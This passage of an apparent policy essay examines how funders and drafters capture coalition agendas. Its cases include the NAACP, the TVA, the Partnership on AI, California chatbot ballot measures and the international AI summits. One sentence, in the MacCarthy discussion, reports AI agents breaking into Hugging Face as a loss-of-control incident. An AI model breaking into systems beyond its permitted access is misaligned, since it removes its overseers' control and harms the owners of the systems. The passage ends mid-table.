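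The letters are good evidence that the NAACP's leaders depended on their funder and anticipated its wishes, and the money clearly determined which lawsuits they could start. It is less clear that White and Johnson would have spent $100,000 on fighting lynching if they had been free to choose in 1930. Johnson's advice in 1924 suggests that he would have done so then. But Witt notes that by 1930 NAACP leaders believed their advertisements had sharply reduced the number of lynchings in the mid-1920s, which would have been a respectable reason to move on. Capture is a plausible reading, and a stronger one than the older story of easy cooperation, but the evidence doesn't rule out that the leaders reluctantly made a choice they thought was right.

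### Paying for support with policy

A coalition can also give up priorities in return for political support. The sociologist Philip Selznick described how this happened at the Tennessee Valley Authority in *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress created the Authority in 1933 to build dams, generate public electricity and develop a poor region of the South. Private power companies opposed it and many local people distrusted an agency from Washington, so it needed supporters in the valley.

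The Authority handed much of its farm programme to the state agricultural colleges, which had advisers in almost every county and close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mainly represented better-off farmers. Selznick called this co-optation, which he defined as bringing outsiders into an organization's leadership or policymaking to remove a threat to its stability or survival. He distinguished two forms. In formal co-optation, an organization gives people seats and duties so that they share responsibility, but keeps the power. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence to people who are already powerful, usually without publicizing it.

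The Authority's agricultural staff came to defend the colleges' interests inside the agency. The Authority gave up much of its plan to keep wide strips of land around its reservoirs publicly owned, which local landowners disliked. It sided against other federal agencies trying to help tenants and poor farmers, and Black farmers and their colleges got little from the programme. The people who made these choices often believed in them and described the arrangement as grass-roots democracy.

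However, the Authority kept its public electricity programme. Selznick thought the support it gained from the farm interests helped the agency survive, so it arguably protected its most important goal by giving up lesser ones. The bargain would look much worse to a tenant farmer than to an electrical engineer. For an AI risk coalition, much depends on whether reducing catastrophic risk is the goal it protects or one it is willing to give up. That goal would be easy to give up because future victims can't take part in the negotiations.

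This case covers only one agency, and the colleges might have shaped farm policy in the valley even if the Authority had never invited them in. But it shows that the groups that join an organization can be very different from those that gain influence over particular parts of its work. A membership list would reveal formal co-optation but miss the informal kind.

### Did foundations redirect the movement or follow it?

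By the 1960s, larger foundations were funding civil rights work. Marshall (2015) gives the harshest account of their motives in *Black Liberation and the Foundations of Social Control*, arguing that the foundations promoted incremental reform to protect the wealthy interests behind them. If that were the main explanation, their money should have arrived early enough to steer the movement, and protest should have faded as the grants took effect.

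J. Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested this sort of claim in *Channeling Black Insurgency* (1986) by comparing the histories of foundation grants and Black protest. They found that most of the money came after the protest and in response to it, so foundations hadn't started the movement. The grants don't explain its decline very well either, since the movement also faced repression, internal splits and uncertainty about what to demand after its major legal victories. But the money went disproportionately to moderate groups with professional staff. Jenkins and Eckert concluded that it had channelled the movement into a more professional form, which may have weakened grassroots protest while helping to secure what the protesters had won.

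A later study by Jenkins and Abigail Halcli covered social movements more generally from 1953 to 1990. *Elite Philanthropy, SNCC, And The Civil Rights Movement* quotes the study's conclusion that foundation support is "overwhelmingly reactive to indigenous protest activism". The Rockefeller Archive Center finds that the Ford Foundation's grants in the late 1960s favoured established organizations working in education and law.

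Funders with this preference can change a movement without changing anybody's mind. Suppose ten groups have ten staff each, and five work on lawsuits while the other five organize protests. A foundation that prefers lawsuits pays the first five groups to double their staff. The protest groups still have 50 people, but their share of the movement's staff has fallen from a half to a third, and lawyers now fill most of the seats at joint meetings. No group has compromised its principles to get a grant, so a search for reluctant letters like White's would find none.

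This also makes timing harder to interpret. Grants that follow a decline in protest may be a harmless response to it, or they may stop protest from recovering. The timing does count against the idea that foundations started the decline, and Francis's case is unusual partly because the Garland Fund arrived so early in the development of the NAACP's litigation.

### A resignation from the Partnership on AI

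In 2016, Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a broad coalition that charities, universities and campaign groups later joined. The digital rights organization Access Now resigned in October 2020 after about a year as a member.

Access Now said in its letter that civil society had an "increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had not found that membership changed the companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society regularly. The members also disagreed so widely that the Partnership's publications were of little use to a group that wanted firm limits. Access Now was campaigning to ban facial recognition that enables mass surveillance and saw no prospect of the Partnership agreeing.

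The letter doesn't mention money, so it isn't direct evidence that company funding steered the Partnership. The disagreement Access Now describes could have produced bland publications in any coalition that included both companies selling a technology and campaigners trying to ban it. Access Now's complaint that the companies didn't change is more troubling, because membership may require campaigners to moderate their demands while letting the companies carry on as before.

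VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* reported that Terah Lyons, the Partnership's director, said in reply that it did work closely with companies to change their behaviour. The Partnership had also taken a definite position against using algorithms to decide who should stay in jail before trial. But VentureBeat noted that the Partnership rarely disclosed which members had contributed to its policy papers. Outsiders therefore couldn't check whether companies had more influence over the papers than other members did.

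Two months after Access Now's resignation, Lyons announced that she was leaving, and Partnership on AI's *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair on Executive Director Transition* (2020) named Rebecca Finlay as acting director. Nothing in the announcement connects the two departures. The Partnership has since worked on subjects closer to catastrophic risk. In 2023 it published voluntary guidance on synthetic media and on the safe deployment of large AI models, with more demanding recommendations for developers of frontier systems. This shows that a coalition with heavy industry involvement can write about frontier risk, but not whether it could recommend something its largest members strongly opposed.

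As far as its letter shows, Access Now lost only a seat at some meetings by leaving, whereas the NAACP would have lost the largest grant anyone had ever offered it.

### The money in AI politics and AI safety

The sums around AI are much larger than the Garland Fund's million dollars, even after adjusting for inflation, and they come from both sides of the argument over regulation.

| Source | Amount | Purpose |
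|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Over $75m reported, $140m claimed | American election campaigns |
| Anthropic | $20m, announced in February 2026 | Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards |
| Open Philanthropy | About $40m, planned in early 2025 | One call for technical safety research |

Leading the Future's backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic's gift is about a seventh of what the network claims to have raised. These amounts aren't strictly comparable, because election money and research grants buy different things over different periods, and Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, funds much more than that single call. But they show why an advocacy group without rich donors would find it hard to turn one away.

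Anthropic's money is difficult to classify because the company sells frontier AI and also wants stronger rules for it. A group that takes its money might sincerely favour testing requirements but hesitate to demand a limit on how fast Anthropic trains its next model, even if nobody mentions the subject. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to compare what such groups asked for before and after they took the money, and compare that with what similar groups asked for without it.

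Philanthropists who care about catastrophic risk can steer their partners too. Open Philanthropy's call for proposals came with a list of 21 research areas. Such a list is a sensible way to get neglected work done, since applicants may not know what is missing. It is also a milder version of what the Garland Fund did in 1929, when it decided that its directors could choose projects better than applicants could. A young researcher with an idea outside the list may well drop it for one on the list, and after three years of that work she will probably think it important.

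Coalition grants raise the same problem more acutely. Suppose a safety foundation pays a trade union to campaign on loss of control, but the union's members mostly worry about their jobs. The union hires two people who know about frontier models and begins to mention extinction in its speeches, while work on its original priority, redundancy pay, slows down. An organizer writing in The Forge gives a small example from outside AI. A funder wanted a press conference, which seemed harmless but distracted the coalition from ideas of its own that everyone expected to work better.

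The foundation in this example may be right about the danger, as the Garland Fund's directors were arguably right about schools, but that doesn't make the union's decision any more its own. If the foundation gave the union unrestricted funds and the members still chose to campaign on loss of control, that would be much stronger evidence that they believed in it.

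## How control of the draft changes what a coalition asks for

Drafting control is the power to write the text that others then accept, amend or refuse. It can be a considerable advantage even when every member has to consent. Walter White wrote the NAACP's memorandum for the Garland Fund himself, after Morris Ernst told him what to put in it. A partner with firm views about a text can often save time by offering to write it.

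Suppose the committee in the valley with the old dam decides to petition the county, and the haulage firm lends its lawyer to write the petition. He offers the villages two versions, one asking for a new road surface this year and the other for one next year. He defines "flood damage" as damage to roads, which seems harmless until someone wants the county to inspect the dam. He circulates the text on Thursday and needs signatures by noon on Friday. Villagers who object get a courteous two-page reply within the hour, but the committee's secretary can't answer him until the evening because she works during the day. Every village is free to refuse, but most sign because a petition about the road is better than no petition. The EU governments that had two days to approve the finished Paris statement were in a similar position.

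### What a drafter can get

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, worked out how much officials gain from this power when they put a budget to a vote and want to spend more than the voters do. The voters can only approve or reject the budget, and if they reject it, spending goes back to a known level.

The same reasoning applies to a coalition deciding how strict developers' duties on catastrophic risk should be, on a scale from 0 to 10 where the status quo is 2. If the members vote by majority, the one in the middle is decisive, since half of the others want stricter duties than she does and half want looser ones. She wants a 6, and the partner writing the draft wants a 3.

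If members can amend the draft freely, they will move it from 3 to 4, then to 5, and finally to 6, where no majority wants to change it further. If they must take the draft or leave it, the decisive member, who wants 6, can only compare the draft with the status quo. The status quo is four points from her position and the draft is three, so she votes for the draft. The drafter gets exactly what it wanted, while she gets a result only one point closer to her position than the status quo.

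If the status quo is already 5, she will reject anything below 5 or above 7, so the best the drafter can do is keep the duties at 5.

| Status quo | Drafts the decisive member accepts | Result if the drafter wants 3 | Result if the drafter wants 9 | Result with free amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 10 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 to 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 to 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

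A poor status quo therefore strengthens the drafter. A new coalition with no agreed position and a deadline next week is near the top of the table, and will probably accept almost any competent text. Safety researchers who write the draft and want a 9 could also use this power to get stricter duties than most members would have chosen.

The model assumes that strictness is the only issue and that the decisive member dislikes a text that is too strict as much as one that is too lax by the same amount. It also assumes that the drafter knows her preference, that everyone knows what will happen if the draft fails, and that there is only one vote. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if she can vote down a 3 and expect a 5 next month, she has good reason to hold out. A drafter who misjudges her limit can lose the vote and gain nothing, for instance by proposing 9 when the status quo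 is 4.

Most coalitions decide by consensus, which limits a drafter much as it limits the summit chairs Tallberg describes. Suppose three members want 3, 6 and 9, all of them must agree, and the status quo is 2. The member who wants 3 will refuse anything above 4, because the status quo is closer to what he wants. He can get 3 if he writes the draft, while the member who wants 9 can get at most 4 if she writes it. Nobody is worse off than under the status quo, but the result depends on who writes the draft.

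### Dilution by consensus

A text can also lose its demanding clauses when nobody controls the draft. Suppose a coalition starts with 20 clauses and lets each member strike any clause it can't accept. Each member objects to two clauses on average, and the objections are unrelated, so any one member has a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given clause.

| Members | Chance that a clause survives | Clauses left, on average |
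|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 12 |
| 10 | 35% | 7 |
| 30 | 4% | Fewer than 1 |

If 30 members each strike two of the 20 clauses at random, almost nothing is left. Real members often object to the same clauses, so more of the text survives. They also tend to soften a clause instead of deleting it, as the UN negotiators did when they kept a goal and removed its numbers. But objections are seldom spread evenly across the clauses. A developer has an obvious reason to oppose a clause that would make it stop training a model, while hardly anyone will strike a sentence about the importance of cooperation.

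This process can happen without a powerful partner or a plan. Its losses are usually spread across the coalition, with most members giving something up. When one partner controls the draft, the losses are more likely to favour that partner. The remedies also differ. Taking control of the draft away from the haulage firm's lawyer would help the villages, but it wouldn't protect a text from which 30 members can each strike clauses. Those members may need a stronger drafter, who can offer each of them something in return for leaving a clause alone.

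### The single negotiating text

Diplomats have a partial remedy for both problems. A mediator writes one draft, shows it to all the parties and asks what is wrong with it, without asking anyone to accept it. She then revises it and asks again. The parties have no drafts of their own to defend, and they have to explain their objections instead of just crossing out clauses. At Camp David in September 1978, American mediators took Egypt and Israel through about 23 drafts in 13 days before asking for a final answer.

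Repeated rounds of criticism reduce the drafter's control, because a party that dislikes a proposal can say so before it has to choose between that proposal and nothing. But the last round is still a take-it-or-leave-it choice, and the drafter decides what goes into it. The drafter may also have interests of its own, as the United States did when it mediated in the Middle East. Some groups look for a drafter with less at stake, as the EU did when it had independent experts write its code of practice for general-purpose AI. A published list of what the drafter removed and why, like the one Kamau promised the UN working group, also lets members check the drafter's decisions.

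### Two rival measures in California

In January 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that campaigns on children and technology, merged their rival California ballot measures on chatbots. The measures were about children's safety rather than catastrophic risk, so the case illustrates drafting power but not the loss of catastrophic risk from a coalition's agenda. Official documents show what each version contained, which makes the case useful.

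OpenAI and Common Sense had been opponents. According to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology groups had fought a similar bill that Common Sense co-sponsored, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. That month Common Sense took its proposals to voters instead, which the Carnegie Endowment says was unusual for technology issues until recently.

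On 5 December the lawyer Thomas Hiltachk filed a competing measure for OpenAI (Ballotpedia, *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*). CalMatters (2026) reports that OpenAI's measure largely reflected existing law. If voters approved both measures, only the one with more votes would take effect. Hiltachk's *AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act* (2025) named the Common Sense measure in the clause that could cancel it. OpenAI's measure could therefore have blocked stricter rules while adding very little to the law.

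Five weeks later Hiltachk's firm, Bell, McAndrews & Hiltachk, filed the merged text as the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). The table compares it with both earlier measures. The Common Sense column follows the state Legislative Analyst's Office's analysis, *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), except for the amendment rule, which comes from Ballotpedia (2025).

| Subject | Common Sense, 2025 | OpenAI, December 2025 | Merged text, January 2026 |
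|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous products | Ban on offering children products that pose an "unacceptable risk" | Chatbots may not operate without a protocol on suicide and self-harm | Annual risk assessments and reasonable steps to reduce the risks |
| Chatbots in video games and voice assistants | Included | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded |
| Independent audits | Yes, with summaries in a public database | None | Yes, with full reports confidential and short summaries public |
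| Sale of children's data | Needs the child's consent, or a parent's if the child is under 13 | No rule | Needs a parent's consent for anyone under 18 |
| State penalties per violation | $25,000 | None | Up to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful or dishonest conduct |
| Damages for families | $5,000 per violation, up to $1m per child, or three times the actual damages if greater | $1,000 per violation, or the actual damages if greater | OpenAI's formula, but only for breaches of the older chatbot duties |
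| Phones in schools | Ban during school time | No rule | No rule |
| Later changes by the Legislature | Simple majority | Two-thirds majority | Two-thirds majority |

The merged text is much stricter than OpenAI's first version, which imposed special duties towards children only when a company knew that a user was a minor. It requires companies to estimate users' ages, and adds parental controls and a ban on advertising that targets children. Compared with the Common Sense measure, it drops the ban on dangerous products, cuts the ordinary penalty by at least 96 per cent and restores the exclusions for games and voice assistants. Its data rules require a parent's consent even for teenagers, but they cover only AI providers that count as businesses under California's privacy act.

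The definition of "child safety risks", which companies must assess and reduce, matters more than most of the figures. The merged text defines these as foreseeable risks of "severe harm", and defines severe harm as "significant physical injury due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm, or threats of violence". Companies' main duty therefore doesn't cover the risk that a chatbot leaves a child severely depressed but physically unhurt. Separate clauses do cover some emotional harm, for example by requiring reasonable measures against output that isolates children from their families.

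### Who moved, and who held the pen

Without the drafts that OpenAI and Common Sense Media exchanged, outsiders can't tell what either side asked for and failed to get. Common Sense Media (2026) described itself as the author of the merged measure, and The News' *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot* quoted its chief executive, James Steyer, as saying "we wrote this initiative to protect kids". But Hiltachk's firm filed the text as an amendment to OpenAI's measure, and he remained the measure's legal proponent. The rule for later changes also matches OpenAI's original word for word. This suggests that the negotiators worked at least partly from OpenAI's text. It doesn't show that OpenAI won the argument over that rule, because Common Sense might have accepted the rule in exchange for audits.

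Timing alone may explain why OpenAI's filing was used. The Attorney General of California's *Child Safety Requirements for Artificial Intelligence Products* (2025) gave the Common Sense measure its official title and summary on 26 December, so it was probably too late to amend that measure, while OpenAI's was still under review. This choice still left OpenAI's side with the legal power to withdraw the measure or go ahead with it.

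The merger also left voters to choose only between the merged text and existing law, much like the decisive member in Romer and Rosenthal's model. If two measures had been on the ballot, each sponsor would have had some reason to move towards what most voters wanted, for fear of losing to the other.

Steyer had a reasonable case for the deal. LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates* reports that he presented it as mainly strategic and said he would use any political tool to get most of what he wanted for children. The governor had just vetoed his preferred bill. A campaign against OpenAI would have been expensive, while a joint one came with at least $10m from the company, according to a Wall Street Journal report that The News cites. Common Sense told KQED that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country. It might well have been,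 but because existing law was weak, Common Sense also had more reason to accept OpenAI's terms.

Other child-safety advocates were angry partly because they had taken no part in the negotiations. John Bennett, who runs the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone, leaving out groups that had been lobbying together for strong laws. In a letter to lawmakers on 4 February, Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) objected to the definition of severe harm, the low penalties, the secrecy of audits and the two-thirds rule. Bennett told LAist that under the two-thirds rule the state couldn't "just come back and change this in a year or two" if new dangers appeared.

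Most of these objections are accurate, but a few go too far. Bennett and colleagues wrote that companies would have to alert parents only when it was certain that a child "will" suffer severe harm, but the clause requires only a "material risk". They said the public would not see the audit reports, which is true of the full reports, but they didn't mention the short summaries. They also said that the measure appeared to prevent class actions, in which many families sue together. The text does not expressly ban class actions, but it preserves a child's right to sue under other state laws "in an individual capacity", and a company's lawyers could argue that this wording rules them out.

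### From the ballot to Adam's Law

OpenAI later paused its effort to qualify the measure for the ballot but did not withdraw it. Decrypt's *Coalition Urges OpenAI to Scrap AI Ballot Measure Over Child Safety Concerns* reported that more than two dozen organizations then asked the company to withdraw it. Adam Billen of Encode AI, one of those organizations, thought OpenAI was keeping the measure as a threat. He said that with $10m in the campaign committee, OpenAI could tell lawmakers that if they didn't do what it wanted, it would collect the signatures and override the legislature.

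If Billen is right, OpenAI was using the measure to give lawmakers more reason to accept a bill it liked. If they rejected its demands, then instead of keeping existing law, they might face a voter-approved statute that they could amend only with a two-thirds majority. But Billen was campaigning against the measure, and he was inferring OpenAI's motives. OpenAI didn't immediately respond to Decrypt. An unfinished ballot measure could also have given lawmakers a reason to pass something stronger before the vote.

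Lawmakers eventually passed their own bill, Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in 2025 after ChatGPT allegedly coached him. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) lists requirements that resemble parts of the merged measure, including crisit support, age checks, parental controls, limits on targeted advertising and a way to report incidents.

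Adam's Law goes further on the point that had most worried the critics. It makes companies liable if they fail to take reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from harming users' mental health. It also covers excessive flattery and emotionally manipulative output, so it does not require physical injury.

This fits the idea that a text gets closer to what most members want when more people can amend it. Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks and Senator Steve Padilla wrote the bill, and OpenAI had to negotiate with them. But the change of drafters is not the only possible explanation. Public anger about chatbots and teenagers may have grown, and OpenAI had changed its approach to state laws. A year earlier it had favoured efforts to stop states from regulating AI, but this time its vice president Ann O'Leary said the company was happy to support the bill.

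The companies kept a good deal of influence over the final text. OpenAI told Forlini that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon had been "equally involved" in the discussions, each with its own main points. Anthropic negotiated its way out of complying, on the ground that it does not allow users under 18.

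## How to tell capture from a legitimate change of priorities

An interest behind a change of priorities can't prove capture alone, because anyone who looks for one will nearly always find it. Anthropic had a respectable reason to ask for a way out of Adam's Law, but it also had an interest in avoiding the cost of compliance. The French government had arguments against dwelling on frontier risk, and it also had a national champion to protect.

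### What counts as proof

Carpenter and Moss (2014) make a similar complaint in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. They argue that scholars and journalists are far too quick to conclude that an industry has captured the agency that oversees it. Suspicious evidence justifies an investigation but doesn't prove capture, just as police should question a son who argued with his father days before the father's murder, but couldn't convict him on the quarrel alone.

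Claims of capture can rest on thin evidence. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He predicted that such a commission would increasingly take the railroads' view as it got older. Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the Commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected this to happen.

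They also object to deducing a law's purpose from its actual effects, the approach favored by George Stigler, the economist whose 1971 essay shaped the field. Any regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so a search for winners will almost certainly find some.

Carpenter and Moss ask anyone alleging capture for three kinds of evidence. First, the accuser should give an account of the public interest that others could show to be mistaken. Second, the accuser should show that policy moved away from the public interest and towards a special interest. Third, the accuser should show that the special interest acted deliberately and plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move. Carpenter and Moss recognize that such a strict test may miss real cases. They think the old regulation of American airlines comes closest to passing, but even that case lacks firm proof of what the industry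 did.

The test also applies to groups other than businesses. Carpenter and Moss note that unions could capture a regulator, as could activists who value safety or the environment more than the public does. In AI policy, funders of safety work could therefore be responsible for capture as well as harmed by it.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, the public is still better off with the regulation than without it. Under strong capture, it would be better to scrap the regulation or replace it completely. Coalition members can likewise ask whether staying is still better than leaving. Access Now evidently decided that the Partnership on AI was no longer worth its time. Before the New Delhi summit, an expert on international governance defended keeping the summit series, telling Transformer that governments would be very grateful to still have it if something bad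 happened around 2029.

### Six questions for a coalition

Carpenter and Moss's standard can be adapted to a coalition as six questions about what happened inside the group. A coalition has no statute to compare its conduct with, and its members may not agree on what the public interest is, but the questions can draw on its founding text, which it usually has, and on its members' own judgements. The table applies the questions to two cases of the valley committee. In both, the committee gave the road eight hours and the dam two, but in the first the haulage firm paid its costs, and in the second the engineer inspected the dam.

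| Question | Haulage firm | Engineer's report |
|---|---|---|
| What was the agreed mandate? | The dam came first, and nobody openly changed that | The dam came first until members voted to change it |
| Who asked for the change? | The firm's manager, with a hint | Members, after the inspection |
| Could the losers object? | Yes, at the risk of losing the firm's money | Yes, and the village below the dam did so before the vote |
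| Did the evidence change? | No | Yes, the dam was sound and the embankment was slipping |
| Who gained? | The firm | Everyone who uses the road, including the firm |
| Can members reverse it? | Only if they can replace the money | Yes, after the next inspection |

The haulage firm gains in both columns because its lorries use the road. Asking who gained is therefore a good way to identify who might have captured the agenda, but the answer is weak evidence that they did. New evidence counts for more, provided that members saw it before they decided rather than looking for it afterwards.

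Agenda capture requires power, but it does not require a plan. Funders have the most effective kind of power when staff have learned to anticipate their wishes, and asking who wanted the change can miss it. If the test for capture requires intent, such a funder will pass. More useful evidence in these cases is what members thought would happen if they refused.

The right to reverse a decision can also be worth less than it seems. The committee could vote next year to give the dam its eight hours back, but by then its dam engineer may have found another job, or the dam may have burst.

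### The case for a wider agenda

Twenty-eight of the United Nations' 193 members accepted the Bletchley Declaration. About 165 governments therefore had no part in writing the mandate that safety advocates accuse later hosts of abandoning. Decisions in the United States and China shape AI for most of the world's countries, which Transformer calls "AI takers". Governments in those countries have good reason to care more about access to the technology, and workers who might lose their jobs to AI have an equally direct interest in the agenda.

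On this view, Bletchley's procedure was defective, and later summits repaired it. When a forum's membership triples, the newcomers have a fair claim to revise what the founders agreed. Wider participation could also help safety work directly. For example, Rachel Adams and partners planned to use the New Delhi summit to launch a research network on AI safety for the global south.

The change can also be defended on the merits of the subject, regardless of who took part. MacCarthy (2025) argues in *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance* that fears of human extinction were always a distraction from the real dangers of advanced AI, and that governments adopted the vague term "AI safety" partly to placate people who held those fears. If he is right, the evidence never justified the original priority, so dropping it required no new evidence.

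However, MacCarthy's own list of real dangers includes cyberattacks of unprecedented power and amateurs making chemical or biological weapons. Some of these could kill many people, so they are catastrophic risks too. His argument would justify a summit that dropped rogue AI but kept bioweapons, whereas the Paris summit's statement mentioned none of these dangers. He also wrote 17 months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, an incident that came nowhere near causing extinction but made loss of control harder to dismiss as far-fetched.

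### The reply on behalf of people with no vote

The best reply is that few people do demand work on catastrophic risk, but this doesn't settle how much priority it deserves. Suppose 90 of the valley's 100 households want the committee to work on the road, and the other ten want it to work on the dam. If the 90 are wrong, the committee can go back to the dam next year, unless the dam bursts first. If it works on the dam and the ten are wrong, the valley has put up with a bad road for a year. When one mistake is so much harder to correct than the other, even a small chance of making it can outweigh the preference of a large majority.

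The vote also leaves out most of the people with something to lose. If 1,000 people live in the valley now and each of the next ten generations is the same size, the current residents are one in 11 of the people with a stake in the dam. Governments from the global south complain that the Bletchley summit made decisions about them without including them. Future people could make the same complaint about every summit, however many countries attend.

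This argument has limits. Nobody elected safety researchers to represent future people, who would also benefit from getting medicines sooner. Delay can cause irreversible harm, as when a child dies because her clinic lacked a diagnosis that AI could have provided. Anyone can claim that their own concern has a tiny chance of ending the world, so such claims need evidence that outsiders can check. The argument justifies guaranteeing catastrophic risk a place on the agenda, but not excluding everything else.

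Carpenter and Moss leave open whether the public interest is what democratic majorities repeatedly choose or what a calculation of everyone's welfare recommends. The wider agenda wins easily under the first definition, but may lose under the second if the calculation includes future people and the chance of catastrophe isn't tiny. Two honest investigators could therefore agree on every fact about the Paris summit and still disagree about whether anyone captured it.

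Asking whether the members heard the argument about irreversible harm before they changed priorities could help distinguish capture from a legitimate change. A forum that hears the argument, doubts the probabilities and publishes its reasons has made a legitimate choice, even if it is wrong. In Paris, the organizers put the scientists' report on this subject in a side event.

### Was the narrow agenda captured first?

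People who think France captured the summits should ask the same questions about Bletchley. On 30 October 2023, two days before that summit began, more than 100 organizations, experts and campaigners sent Prime Minister Rishi Sunak an open letter calling it "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) lists signatories including the American and European trade union confederations, Amnesty International, Mozilla and Access Now. Cantwell-Corn works for Connected by Data, which coordinated the letter with Britain's Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group.

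The letter's signatories made two complaints. They objected to the procedure because the summit was a "closed door event" that had marginalized the workers and communities most affected by AI. They also objected to the subject because the summit focused on speculation about the existential risks of systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules", while algorithms were already firing people and profiling loan applicants by postcode. They didn't dismiss future risks, and argued that dealing with present risks would lay the foundations for managing future ones.

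The complaint about procedure was largely fair. Civil society groups weren't entirely absent, since the UK government (2023) had said they would attend and the letter itself called their involvement "selective and limited". Verdict reported that Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had explained that only 100 people could come because the venue was small, but the British government had chosen the venue.

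The question of who asked for the summit is also awkward for its defenders. In March 2023, the government's AI policy still put growth ahead of emerging risks. In May, the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met Sunak, discussed how severe the existential risk was and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. He announced one in June. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) recount this sequence in *From Turing to Tomorrow* and add that the government also turned towards safety a £100m taskforce set up mainly to give Britain its own AI capabilities. All three work or write for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in the safety field, so they have little reason to exaggerate the companies' part.

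They also record facts that point the other way. A House of Lords committee had proposed a global summit on AI ethics in 2018. By mid-2023, ChatGPT had shown what the new systems could do, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, had left Google to speak freely about its dangers. Sunak declined to "rush to regulate", which suited the companies, but he also set up an institute to test their models and said that developers shouldn't mark their own homework.

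A related charge concerns the funders of safety work. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It warned that the network might be "boxing out other worries" and helping the AI companies it had ties to. Lazzaro's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (2023) described the influence as covert. If so, that would be serious, because people can't object to influence they don't know about.

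Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, thinks it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funding organization has an interest. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports his objection. It also reports that Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls and a major executive action due the following week.

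Britain had similar entanglements. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) reported that Paul Christiano, a member of the government's AI taskforce, was working at OpenAI when Open Philanthropy gave it $30m in 2017. At the time, he also advised Open Philanthropy and lived with its executive director, who later advised Christiano's research centre. That centre became one of the government's partners for the summit.

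These reports show close ties and extensive access, but they don't identify a policy that an official adopted against their own judgement to please a funder. Later events also went against the prediction that safety funders would crowd out other concerns. President Biden's executive order, issued about two weeks after the Politico report, covered discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as frontier models.

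The investor David Sacks made the much larger claim in 2025 that Open Philanthropy's money had bought a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Fortune (2025), his evidence was a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China, but only 39 per cent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show what one foundation did. Sacks also favours very light regulation. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) is more persuasive because the group takes long-term risks seriously. AlgorithmWatch complains that the movements most associated with those risks "receive outsized resources", partly because their views suit Silicon Valley. Such an imbalance makes capture possible but doesn't prove that it happened.

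Companies and safety funders clearly had a lot of influence over the Bletchley agenda, and there is perhaps a one-in-three chance that this amounted to capture. The main difference from Paris is that governments gave the risks more attention before Bletchley as new evidence of them appeared, whereas the Paris host gave them less attention even though further evidence had appeared.

### Who gained when the agenda widened

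Amnesty International signed the 2023 letter, and its response to the New Delhi summit suggests that the later summits didn't correct the faults of Bletchley. It said governments had made no concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" such as biometric surveillance and predictive policing. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* also quotes the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, which thought the summit promised "little more than spectacle". A coalition of similar groups reported that the organizers hadn't meaningfully taken up calls for transparency duties and independent oversight.

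The summit was open to the public, but Alanoca and Okolo note that it coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. They also report the journalist Karen Hao's warning that companies were gaining control over what words such as "sovereignty" mean. For example, a government may announce that it has achieved AI sovereignty after building its public services on a closed American model that it can't inspect.

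In 2023, some campaigners for AI ethics and some for AI safety accused each other of distracting governments from the real problem. Both groups now hold many of their meetings on the edges of the official programme. When catastrophic risk lost its place, investment and access to AI took it, not the concerns in the civil-society letter. These priorities suited the companies on the main stage and many of the governments. Abhishek Singh told Transformer that one of India's goals was to present the country as "the service provider for AI for the whole world".

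Companies' prominence at a summit doesn't show that they asked for the change in priorities. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) offers some evidence about how companies exert influence, though in the United States rather than at summits. It draws on 17 interviews held in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The table shows the channels interviewees named most often, except the media, which came up in seven interviews.

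| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | Example from an interviewee |
|---|---|---|
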